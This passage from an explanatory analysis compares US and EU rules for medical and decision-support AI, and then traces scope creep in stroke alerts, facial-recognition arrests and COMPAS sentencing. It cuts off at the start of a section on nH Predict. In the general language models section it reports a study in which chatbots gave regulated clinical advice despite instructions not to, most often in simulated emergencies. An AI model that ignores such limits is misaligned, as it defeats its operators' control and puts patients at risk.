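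Comparison with a predicate can also let weak evidence spread. The Medical Republic's *AI health tools not actually tested on health outcomes* reports on a study of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Makers had tested only three for whether they improved patients' health, and the researchers blamed chains of predicates for passing gaps in the evidence from one product to the next. Some software, such as a tool that measures a bone, can reasonably skip such a trial and show only that its measurements are right. But the FDA accepted ContaCT partly because published research linked faster stroke treatment to better recovery. A later product that matches ContaCT's speed relies on the same argument without anyone having checked that notifications lead to faster treatment.

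### The international matrix

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published a framework in 2014 for judging the risk of medical software. It sorts software into four categories, from I (lowest impact) to IV (highest), by how serious the patient's situation is and what the output is used for.

| Patient's situation | Informs a decision | Drives a decision | Treats or diagnoses |
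|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | II | III | IV |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Non-serious | I | I | II |

Software "informs" if it provides options or background that won't trigger action soon. It "drives" if it guides the next test or treatment, and the framework includes triage in this category. It "treats or diagnoses" if someone will soon act directly on its output. In a critical situation, accurate or timely action is vital to prevent death or long-term disability. A serious situation usually develops more slowly and is often curable, though delay can still cause lasting harm.

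The next table places the earlier example's four uses in the matrix, assuming a serious illness, and adds the EU classes discussed below.

| Use | What the output does | IMDRF category | EU class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort the queue | Drives | II | IIa |
| Refer flagged people | Drives | II | IIa |
| Clear unflagged people | Diagnoses | III | IIb |
| Make the final decision | Diagnoses | III | IIb |

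Clearing people counts as diagnosis even if the software only reports that it found nothing, because the framework treats screening and detection as diagnosis and, in this case, nobody looks further after a negative result.

The matrix groups the four uses into the same pairs as the worst single-case harm in the earlier cost table. Like that measure, it ignores how common the illness is and how many people the errors affect, so it treats the uses in each pair as equal even though their total harm differed widely. It also assigns category III both to a tool that sorts a queue of stroke patients and to one that rules out a slower disease without human review.

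The boundary between informing and driving is hard to apply. The FDA used the framework in its 2019 draft guidance on decision support, and commenters asked for help telling the two apart, according to the FDA's slides *Clinical Decision Support Software Final Guidance* (2022). In 2022, the FDA dropped the framework from its criteria for exempting software.

### How the EU's Rule 11 differs

Rule 11 of the EU regulation, as adopted in 2017, classifies software by the worst effect that decisions made with it could have. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. The rule covers software that monitors the body's functions separately and puts all other software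 in class I.

The rule's text doesn't distinguish between informing, driving and making a decision. Read literally, it could put a tool that only sorts a queue of cancer scans in class III, because a delayed diagnosis can be fatal. EU guidance from 2019 softened the rule by restoring the IMDRF's distinctions, which gives the classes in the table. For a critical illness, the first two uses in the table move up to class IIb and the other two to class III.

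The IMDRF's categories and Rule 11 differ more at the bottom of the scale. Software that only informs a decision about a minor illness is in the IMDRF's lowest category, but Rule 11 puts it in class IIa. An independent organisation called a notified body must therefore assess it before sale, whereas makers can certify most class I software themselves.

Software that counts as a medical device in the EU may not count as one in the US. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case brought by the French trade association Snitem, that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions. The FDA's guidance lists drug interaction alerts among its examples of software that US law excludes from the definition of a device.

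### The American exemption for decision support

Congress created this exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Software qualifies if it meets four criteria:

1. it does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a sensor system;
2. it displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or treatment guidelines;
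3. it supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition;
4. it enables them to review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The first criterion excludes ContaCT, IDx-DR and every program that reads mammograms, however modest their outputs. Software can use a radiologist's written report on the same image and still meet the criterion, because the report counts as medical information. One blood-sugar result is also medical information, while the stream of readings from a continuous monitor is a pattern. Sorting by type of data makes the rule easier to apply, but it is only a rough guide to risk, because a wrong recommendation based on a written report can hurt a patient as badly as one based on an image.

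The third criterion covers only advice to professionals, so software that makes recommendations to patients doesn't qualify. The FDA may still choose not to regulate some of it under other policies.

### From a list of options to one recommendation

Under the FDA's 2022 interpretation of the third criterion, software could list diagnoses or treatments, even with the best option first, without being a device. A program that gave a single answer, or a patient's risk score for a particular disease, was a device. In the FDA's webinar *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), an official explained that people are more likely to accept a single answer without considering other information, so a list should reduce automation bias.

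In January 2026 the FDA relaxed this position. It still holds that software giving a specific output or directive fails the third criterion. But if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA now intends not to enforce device requirements. It also deleted the statement about risk scores and added some risk scores to its examples of software covered by this leniency. The table pairs some of these examples with similar software that the FDA still regulates. The last column comes from a later FDA presentation, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026).

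| Tolerated | Still regulated | Other criteria failed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of future heart problems, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | The same risk for the next 24 hours | 4 |
| The same risk score | One that also uses genetic data with no established relevance | 1 and 2 |
| One antibiotic to consider, based on symptoms and medical history | One that also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | 1 |
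| One care pathway for chronic back pain | One care pathway for acute back pain after an injury | 4 |
| Risk of death 90 days and a year after a lung transplant | Risk of death in hospital, from near-real-time measurements, to guide urgent care | 4 |

In every row, both programs give a single recommendation or score. They differ in the data they use or in how quickly someone has to act, so a maker can no longer predict the FDA's position from the form of the output alone.

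Urgency matters because a clinician in a hurry has no time to check the software's reasoning. The FDA therefore still regulates software that raises an alarm for stroke or sepsis, even if it uses only ordinary medical records. But it doesn't define how soon a predicted event must be to count as urgent. Two device lawyers, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), point out in their commentary *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that a 24-hour prediction needs review but that nobody knows which longer period would be acceptable. The FDA gives software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure as an example of time-critical software, but doesn't state a period.

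### Can the clinician check the basis?

The FDA recommends that makers meet the fourth criterion by explaining in plain language what the software is for, what data it needs, how they developed it and how well it performed in tests. It also recommends that the software show relevant facts and flag missing data for each patient.

Two of the FDA's example programs have the same form of output but different legal status. One ranks chemotherapy drugs using a database of clinical studies. It gives the doctor the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient, so it can be exempt. The other ranks treatments for depression in much the same way, but it is a device because it doesn't provide the reports or identify the best-matching studies.

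This approach rewards openness, but it depends on what the software enables clinicians to do, which may differ from what they actually do. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, wrong predictions made clinicians less accurate even though the clinicians had each patient's case in front of them. Someone with the time and information to check advice can still follow it when it is wrong. The FDA says some developers may need usability tests. These would be more convincing if they included wrong recommendations and measured how often clinicians rejected them.

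The exemption can greatly reduce the evidence a maker needs. Suppose the test in the earlier example worked from ordinary medical records, and the illness was not urgent. If it suggested a referral to a doctor and explained why, the maker might be able to sell it without any FDA review. If it cleared people without involving a doctor, it would fail the third and fourth criteria, and the maker would probably have to show how many ill people it missed.

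### Arguments over the change

According to the law firm Frier Levitt, critics of the 2022 approach said it forced developers to build artificial choices into their tools when clinical guidelines pointed to one best treatment. This objection is fair, because listing clearly worse options adds reading without adding much safety, and a doctor in a hurry may take the first option anyway. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that many people also thought the FDA had gone beyond what Congress intended.

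The old guidance, from 2022, treated both risk scores and treatment recommendations as too specific for the exemption. Including risk scores was particularly hard to defend, because a doctor given a score of 7% still has to decide whether that is high enough to justify treating the patient, while a recommendation to treat already includes that decision.

The main argument against the change is the FDA's own earlier concern about automation bias. The fourth criterion is now supposed to address that concern, but the FDA has also asked for less detailed explanations than before, to avoid overloading clinicians. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome the reduced detail for companies with complex or proprietary algorithms. They think the FDA has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, but warn that risk scores and likely diagnoses could endanger patients without proper validation.

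The term "clinically appropriate" also poses a practical problem. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that the FDA left it undefined. Someone has to decide that a patient has only one appropriate option, and this will often be the software. If the software misjudges the patient, it may hide the right option when the doctor most needs to see it. A list of options would give the doctor a chance to notice the error.

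Tolerating single recommendations seems reasonable where a published guideline clearly supports one option, because a doctor can check the guideline. It seems much less reasonable for a statistical model whose accuracy nobody outside the company has examined. The FDA's policy covers both, but the agency has promised only not to enforce the rules, so it could withdraw the policy later.

### Off-label use

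The rules on intended use apply mainly to makers, but doctors decide how to use a product. US law prevents the FDA from interfering when a practitioner uses a legally marketed device on a patient for a condition outside its label. Under the regulation in the eCFR, an authorised device doesn't gain a new intended use just because its maker knows that health care providers use it this way. If the maker's sales staff taught hospitals to do so, that would be evidence that the maker intended the new use.

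A radiologist could therefore start treating the absence of a ContaCT notification as a negative result, and Viz.ai would not have to produce new evidence just because it learned of this. The statute protects a practitioner treating a patient, so it less clearly covers a hospital policy of leaving all unflagged scans unread.

### Wellness products

The Cures Act also exempts software that encourages a healthy lifestyle, provided it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. In 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to WHOOP, which presented its wearable device's blood pressure estimates as a wellness feature. The FDA said that measuring blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, so the feature was a medical device despite the wellness label.

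In January 2026 the FDA largely abandoned that argument. Its revised wellness guidance accepts non-invasive estimates of blood pressure, blood sugar and similar measures if the outputs are solely for wellness. The maker must not claim that the product diagnoses disease, replaces an authorised device or guides medical treatment. Numbers that resemble clinical measurements need validation, though the maker's own testing can be enough.

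Gonzalez and Newberger had considered the warning letter legally weak. They expect the new guidance to help smaller companies. When those companies asked the FDA about similar features, the agency told them the features were devices, while large companies sold unregulated heart-rate monitors. But Gonzalez and Newberger find the rules on thresholds confusing. A product may suggest seeing a health professional when a reading is outside a range "appropriate for general wellness use", but it may not call the reading abnormal or use a clinical threshold.

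The ban on medical claims restricts the wording around a blood pressure reading more than what users can infer from it. A user who sees 150/95 can find out in seconds that doctors consider it high. A falsely normal reading may be more dangerous, because a person with untreated high blood pressure could take it as a reason not to see a doctor, and the ban does nothing to prevent that.

### General language models

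General chatbots are an even harder case, because users can ask them medical questions even when their makers avoid medical claims. *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tested whether two popular language models would act like regulated decision-support software by simulating a clinician asking for help in a range of scenarios. Both models readily gave the kind of advice the FDA regulates, although it had authorised neither for this purpose. According to Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*, they did so even when the researchers had told them not to, and most often in simulated emergencies.

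The emergencies matter because urgent advice can't meet the fourth criterion. The experiment shows that a general model can perform a regulated function without a medical claim, and that an instruction to stay within the exemption is a weak control. The models are now old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. The experiment doesn't show that the models were legally devices, since that depends on their makers' intent.

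A maker's knowledge of how its product is used could matter more for a chatbot than it does for off-label use. The protection for makers who know about other uses covers only products that the FDA has authorised or exempted from premarket notification, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that has never been through that process. If the chatbot's maker knows that doctors use it for diagnosis, the FDA could arguably treat that knowledge as evidence of intended use.

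The argument that an AI system is a medical device is stronger when a company builds it as a health product. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that ChatGPT Health is an unregulated medical device because its intended use includes diagnosing symptoms and referring people to care. When such a product advises patients, the exemption for decision support would not apply, because it covers only advice to professionals.

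As of September 2026, no medical device on the US market used generative AI in a regulated way, according to MedTech Dive. The FDA had published a discussion paper in August on how it might assess such devices. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes a grid much like the IMDRF's, with the harm a wrong output could cause on one side and four levels of activity on the other: giving information without directing action, directing action, taking action under a professional's supervision, and acting autonomously.

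Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* explains that a risk score for future heart problems would be at the first level and a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care at the second. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not move an output to a lower level. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) agrees on this point but asks for clear criteria. If a chatbot tells someone that their chest pain could come from the heart and asks whether anyone can drive them to a hospital, it is hard to say whether the chatbot has directed an action.

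The Chamber also warns that sharp boundaries would encourage makers to design products around the categories instead of the risk. It wants the FDA to consider both the error of sending people to hospital unnecessarily and the error of not sending people who need to go. These are the false alarms and misses in the earlier cost table, and the proposed grid doesn't count them separately.

The FDA's discussion paper is not guidance and changes no rules. It leaves open whether a particular generative AI function is a device, as Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). For a general chatbot, the answer determines whether the maker must give the FDA any evidence.

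## Does calling a system preparatory or advisory lighten its legal duties?

A company that sells AI to banks, employers or public offices can describe its product as an aid that prepares information for the person who decides. Under EU law, this description can remove most of the legal duties attached to the product, but only if it fits the product's task. Under the AI Act of 2024, the duties depend mainly on the purpose the company states in advance. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) interprets it, they also depend on what people do with the output.

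### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must manage the system's risks, keep technical records, show that it is accurate and design it so that people can oversee it.

A system can be high-risk for either of two reasons. It may be a product that already needs an outside assessment, such as a medical device, or a safety component of such a product. Or its intended purpose may be on the list in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, essential services, policing and migration. Software that sorts CVs and software that scores people's credit are on the list.

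The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends for it, including the context and conditions of use described in the provider's instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is a use outside that purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. For example, a company might sell a tool that marks spelling mistakes in essays, and teachers might use the number of mistakes as a grade.

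Providers of high-risk systems have to assess the risks of foreseeable misuse. But whether a system is high-risk usually depends on its intended purpose, which by definition excludes misuse. The spelling tool's provider could therefore avoid the duty to assess the risk of teachers misusing it.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (19 May 2026) would close part of this gap. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of its intended purpose. A disclaimer is not enough if the rest of the presentation contradicts it. For example, terms of service that forbid using a chatbot in recruitment won't help a provider whose website shows the chatbot ranking job applicants.

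Adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system off the high-risk list either. The European Commission reasons that a reviewer doesn't change what the system is for, and that high-risk systems must have human oversight anyway.

### The four exemptions

Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some listed systems because they don't materially influence the outcome of a decision. To qualify, a system needs to meet only one of four conditions. For each condition, the table gives an example from the draft guidelines and a similar task that would not qualify.

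| Condition | Can be exempt | Not exempt under this condition |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Filing visa documents in fixed folders and marking exact duplicates | Labelling the documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing officials' past decisions on benefits, for quality control | Inferring criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
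| Preparatory task | Giving an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending an outcome for the case |

The Commission wants all four conditions read narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. The third allows the system the largest role. Under it, the system can flag a decision that differs from earlier ones. An official may then change the decision, but only after fully reviewing the evidence.

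In most rows, the system loses its exemption when it starts to evaluate the case. Similarly, in recruitment, a tool that organises the information in CVs for recruiters to search can be exempt, but one that supports a recruiter's decision can be high-risk, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026).

The draft treats scoring or ranking as more than a narrow procedural task, so a tool that sorts benefit claims by apparent merit would probably not be exempt, even if an official reads every claim. This boundary differs from the one in the earlier table, where sorting a queue did the least total harm of the four uses. The draft's approach seems sensible, because an official can easily mistake a claim's place in the queue for a judgement about the case.

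The conditions also don't depend on how often a system makes mistakes. The Commission says there is no separate assessment of whether an exempt system poses a risk. Suppose the visa tool misfiles one document in fifty. An official might then refuse someone a visa because a bank statement seems to be missing, but the tool's task would still be narrow and procedural.

A provider can't avoid the rules by splitting a product into small parts. If one module extracts qualifications from CVs, another compares them with the job advertisement and a third ranks the results, each might look procedural. The draft treats them as a single system if their joint output materially influences decisions about individuals, and it applies the same principle to AI agents that work together. A module can still be exempt if it is genuinely separate and doesn't contribute to the decision.

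These exemptions don't cover AI that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product. The maker of a medical device that needs an outside assessment therefore can't use Article 6(3), however modest the device's output.

### Profiling

A listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability, finances or performance at work. Sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, because it may involve no judgement or prediction about them.

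One of the Commission's examples is a tool that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring decisions. It could qualify for the exemption for detecting patterns, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. A customs tool that rates the risk of shipments does not profile anyone, because it assesses goods rather than people.

This exception is a major reason that powerful systems remain classed as high-risk. Nearly any system that scores individuals on their likely behaviour is profiling them, so calling a credit score "preparatory" would not exempt it under the AI Act.

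### Self-assessment and registration

The provider decides whether its system qualifies for the exemption. Before selling the system, it must document the system's intended purpose, why the system is on the list, which condition exempts it and why it doesn't profile anyone. The provider must show this assessment to the authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. The provider and its customers are then exempt from the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

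The Commission had proposed dropping registration for exempt systems because it considered the burden excessive, as Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. The Council and the European Parliament restored the requirement during negotiations, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. In late July, after the amended law had appeared, the compliance company Secure Privacy's article *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) still listed a documented assessment and a database entry as requirements for the exemption.

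Authorities can later check a provider's classification of its system, order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and fine it for misclassifying the system to avoid them. But the required assessment contains no error rates or evidence of how people use the output, so an authority that reads only this document would learn what the provider says the system is for but little about whether officials have started to treat its output as a recommendation.

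### Changing a system's purpose

A customer can also turn an exempt system into a high-risk one. Under Article 25, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The same applies to someone who puts their own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it.

If an employer buys a tool for searching CVs and reconfigures it to rank applicants, the employer has to manage the risks, document the system and show that it is accurate, although it may know little about how the model works. The original provider normally has to cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Such a disclaimer can therefore leave the employer without the documents it needs, even though it doesn't protect the provider from the effects of its own marketing.

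Article 25 is stricter than the American rules on medical devices, which largely leave doctors free to use a product outside its label. But it is unclear how much has to change before the article applies. If recruiters gradually stop reading past the first page of search results, they are using the tool to select applicants, even though nobody has altered it or written down a new purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

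### Dates and status

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems on the Annex III list and a year later for AI in regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. One reason was a shortage of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by then.

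Systems already on the market when the rules take effect are mostly exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

The Commission does not appear to have adopted final guidelines by early December 2026, so the examples above could still change. Even the final version won't be binding, because only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

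### The SCHUFA judgment

The GDPR already applies, and the CJEU has ruled on a company that described its work as preparatory. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sells this score to banks. A bank refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked what data the agency held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

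Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU considered whether SCHUFA's score was itself such a decision. Its argument went as follows:

1. "Decision" has a broad meaning. It covers any act that can significantly affect a person, which can include calculating a score.
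2. SCHUFA produces the score by automated profiling, which nobody in the case disputed.
3. The score significantly affects people, because a bank that receives a low one refuses the loan "in almost all cases".
4. Therefore, when a score plays a determining role in whether someone gets credit, producing it is an automated decision.

The second step matters most for systems described as only advisory. The CJEU asked whether the scoring was automated, not whether the bank's final decision was, so having a bank employee sign every refusal doesn't take the score outside Article 22.

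The judges also pointed out that if they treated the score as merely preparatory, OQ could not get an explanation of it from anyone. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The judgment doesn't ban credit scores, because the GDPR allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on explicit consent. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. The CJEU left it to a German court to decide whether German law provided a valid exception for SCHUFA. That court had serious doubts, because the German law regulated the use of scores but not their calculation.

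### What counts as drawing strongly?

The CJEU was asked about a bank that "draws strongly" on a score, but it did not say how strong the influence has to be. As Verfassungsblog (2023) notes, the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how banks behave. If another court found that banks refused only half of the applicants with low scores, the third step of the argument would be much weaker.

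The finding also concerned only low scores. The judgment does not require a high score to guarantee a loan, so it can be enough that a low score blocks one.

The share of low-scoring applicants a bank refuses doesn't by itself show how much the score affects its decisions. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of 100 applicants with low scores. If its staff would have refused 90 of the same people without seeing the score, because their incomes were too low, the score changed only about five decisions. If staff would have refused only 30, it changed about 65. To find out which is true, the bank would need to have staff judge some applications without the score, much as researchers do in experiments on reliance.

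The test also makes an agency's legal position depend on its customers. The same score could be an automated decision at a bank that almost always follows it, but only one piece of information at a bank that often overrules it. An agency that wants to stay outside Article 22 would need to know how all its customers use its scores.

The reasoning should extend beyond credit, for example to an outside company's hiring scores if employers nearly always follow them. It is less certain to apply to a bank that calculates its own scores. The gap in protection arose because one company had the information needed to explain the score and another made the final decision. A bank that does both can't refer the applicant to another company for an explanation.

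A later case, described in *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), concerned an Austrian woman whose mobile phone operator refused her a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the CJEU ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used her data to reach its result. A mathematical formula alone would not be enough. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. The ruling makes the duties that follow from meeting the "strongly" test more demanding, but doesn't clarify the test.

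### Should modest tasks have light rules?

There is a strong case for exempting tools that file documents, find duplicates or return incomplete forms. Full high-risk duties could cost a small provider more than the tool earns, and the public office might go back to doing the work by hand, which also produces errors. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus mainly gave the EU more time. If the duties are too heavy, exempting minor tasks matters even more.

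But heavy duties also make it more tempting for providers to understate what a powerful tool does. The provider writes and judges the description itself and saves compliance costs immediately, while it risks a fine only if an authority looks closely. The profiling exception limits this problem for systems that score people, but does less for tools that control what an official reads. For example, a language model that summarises a long asylum file makes no recommendation, but it has to leave things out, and the official may never learn that it omitted the one document that supported the applicant's story.

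Registration is a small burden and makes such tools visible, so the Council and Parliament were probably right to keep it. It would be more useful if providers also had to report, after some months of use, how often the tool made mistakes and how often people checked the original documents.

The SCHUFA test is harder to avoid with careful wording, because it depends on what banks do. But a provider can't apply it before launch, because nobody has used the system yet, and it may protect people only after a long dispute. OQ complained to the data protection authority in October 2018, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023.

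## How have systems come to be used beyond their defined task?

Banks gave SCHUFA's credit score more weight than SCHUFA's own description suggested. Many other systems have undergone similar scope creep, which is the use of a system for a task, population or consequence outside its stated use. It can happen without any change to the software. The five cases below come from hospitals, police work, courts, insurance and people's homes. One is still before a court and consists largely of allegations.

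### Stroke alerts taken as diagnoses

ContaCT and similar products alert a specialist to a possible blockage in a large brain artery, and a radiologist still reads every scan. In April 2022 the FDA sent health care providers a letter, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*, because information from ordinary use suggested that some of them might not know this. The FDA reminded them that the software can't rule out a blockage and that a product may not cover every artery, and warned that relying on it for diagnosis could lead to misdiagnosis, injury or death. It gave no figures on how often clinicians had relied on the software this way and described no patient who had come to harm.

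Anyone using the software for diagnosis would need to know how many blockages it misses across all the arteries where doctors might treat them. *Real-World Performance of Large Vessel Occlusion Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Triage and Notification* (Kunst, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) measured this for two products at two stroke centres.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity reported by the maker | 97% | 87.8% |
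| Sensitivity in the two main arteries | 85.3% | 90.7% |
| With the next branches included | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| With all the large arteries included | 59.9% | 59.4% |
| Scans with no result | 79 of 704 | 20 of 642 |

The maker's figures for hospital B's product are the same as ContaCT's. In the two main arteries, the product did better than its maker had reported, with a specificity of 97.9% compared with the maker's 89.6%. But it missed four in ten of all the blockages in the study. The true share could be higher, because Kunst and colleagues treated the original radiology report as correct and so didn't count blockages the radiologist had also missed.

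The absence of an alert can mean that the software found nothing, that the blockage is in an artery it doesn't cover, or that it never analysed the scan. At hospital A, 11% of scans had no result. *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery* cites a multi-centre evaluation with the same weakness, in which sensitivity was only 69.2% in the smaller branches. Some patients with blockages in these branches could benefit from clot removal.

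In July 2023 the FDA added the study by Kunst and colleagues to its letter but left its recommendations unchanged. It was also working with manufacturers to inform clinicians about the products' intended use and design. This information might help a doctor who had misunderstood the software, but probably not one who knew the rule and was in a hurry.

### Face matches treated as grounds for arrest

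Police facial recognition software compares a photograph of a suspect with a database of faces and returns the closest matches. Police departments commonly describe these matches as leads that officers still have to investigate, but some officers have made arrests after little investigation.

One of the best-documented cases began with the theft of watches from a Detroit shop in 2018. Michigan's state police searched their database with a blurry image from the shop's camera, and facial recognition software returned an old driving-licence photograph of Robert Williams. They warned in their report that the match was only a lead and did not amount to probable cause, the evidence police need for an arrest. Detroit police then showed a line-up that included the photograph to a security contractor who had seen the thief only on the video, and she picked Williams. In January 2020 officers arrested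 him outside his home, in front of his family, and held him for about 30 hours.

The police had no evidence of how likely such a match was to be right. Suppose a database holds 10 million faces, and the software wrongly matches one stranger in a million to the thief. The search will then return about ten innocent people. It can return the thief only if the thief's photograph is in the database, and even then a candidate picked at random has about a one in eleven chance of being the thief.

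The line-up added little evidence because the software had picked Williams for his resemblance to the man in the video, and a witness who knew that man only from the video was likely to notice the same resemblance. The police in effect counted one piece of evidence twice, as radiologists did in the earlier experiment with AI advice.

CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in recent years. The true number could be higher, because defendants don't always learn that police ran a search. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) describes a Tennessee woman whom US Marshals arrested in July 2025 and who spent six months in jail. She is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million. According to McConvey's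 *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (2026), her complaint alleges that police treated the facial recognition match as probable cause without corroborating evidence.

Detroit settled with Williams in June 2024 for $300,000 and changed its rules. Its police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a face recognition match, or because of a line-up that directly follows one. They need independent evidence linking the person to the crime before they hold the line-up. The city also agreed to train officers and to audit cases back to 2017 in which police used the technology to get arrest warrants. The rule on line-ups is the most valuable part, because a ban on arrests based "solely" on a match would not have protected Williams, since the police could have cited the contractor's identification as further evidence.

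A similar dispute has reached court. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. According to his complaint, the department's policy already allowed officers to use face recognition matches only as leads. In November 2026 a federal judge ruled that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" and let the suit proceed. The judge also refused, at this stage, to give the detective the immunity that often protects officials from such suits, but has not found the detective liable.

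A lawsuit in Reno, Nevada, involves a match from a private security system. Burt (2026) writes in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* that the city's liability depends on how it trained its officers. In Florida, a man is suing several law enforcement agencies, according to ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026).

### COMPAS scores in sentencing

COMPAS is a commercial program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. Its stated task was to help corrections departments decide on treatment, supervision and parole. In Wisconsin, officials also put the scores in the reports that judges read before sentencing.

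In 2013 a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The COMPAS risk assessment had rated him a high risk on all three of its scales, and the judge cited it, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, in ruling out probation. But the COMPAS report had warned against using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long.

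Nobody had yet tested COMPAS on Wisconsin's own offenders. Even an accurate score would only have estimated the chance of another crime, and a judge also needs to know how much a prison term would reduce that chance and how much punishment the offence deserves. Loomis also couldn't check how the program had weighted the facts about him, because its maker kept the method secret.

It is hard to show the score harmed Loomis, since the judge later said the sentence would have been the same without it. The effect is clearer in another Wisconsin case, which the news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016. Paul Zilly had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, and the prosecution and defence had agreed on a year in county jail. The judge saw his COMPAS scores, rejected the deal and imposed two years in state prison. After the program's co-developer testified that he hadn't designed it for sentencing,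 the judge cut the term to 18 months and said the original sentence would probably have been the same length without the scores.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to go on considering COMPAS scores, with limits. A judge may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or how long the sentence is, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely in the community under supervision. The judge must also give other reasons that support the sentence. Reports that contain a score must warn that:

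- its method is a trade secret;
- it describes groups of offenders, not the individual;
- some studies suggest that it rates too many minority offenders as high risk;
- nobody has validated it for Wisconsin's population;
- corrections departments, not sentencing judges, were its intended users.

These limits are hard to enforce. A judge who has read "high risk" can't forget it, and can usually find other reasons in the defendant's record for a long sentence. Loomis's report already included a warning, and the judge cited the score anyway.

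### A length-of-stay estimate and the end of insurance cover

Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide the benefits of Medicare, the US health programme for older people. They cover a stay in a skilled nursing facility only while the patient needs skilled care every day. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses a program, nH Predict, to estimate how long a stay will last by comparing the patient with similar past patients.

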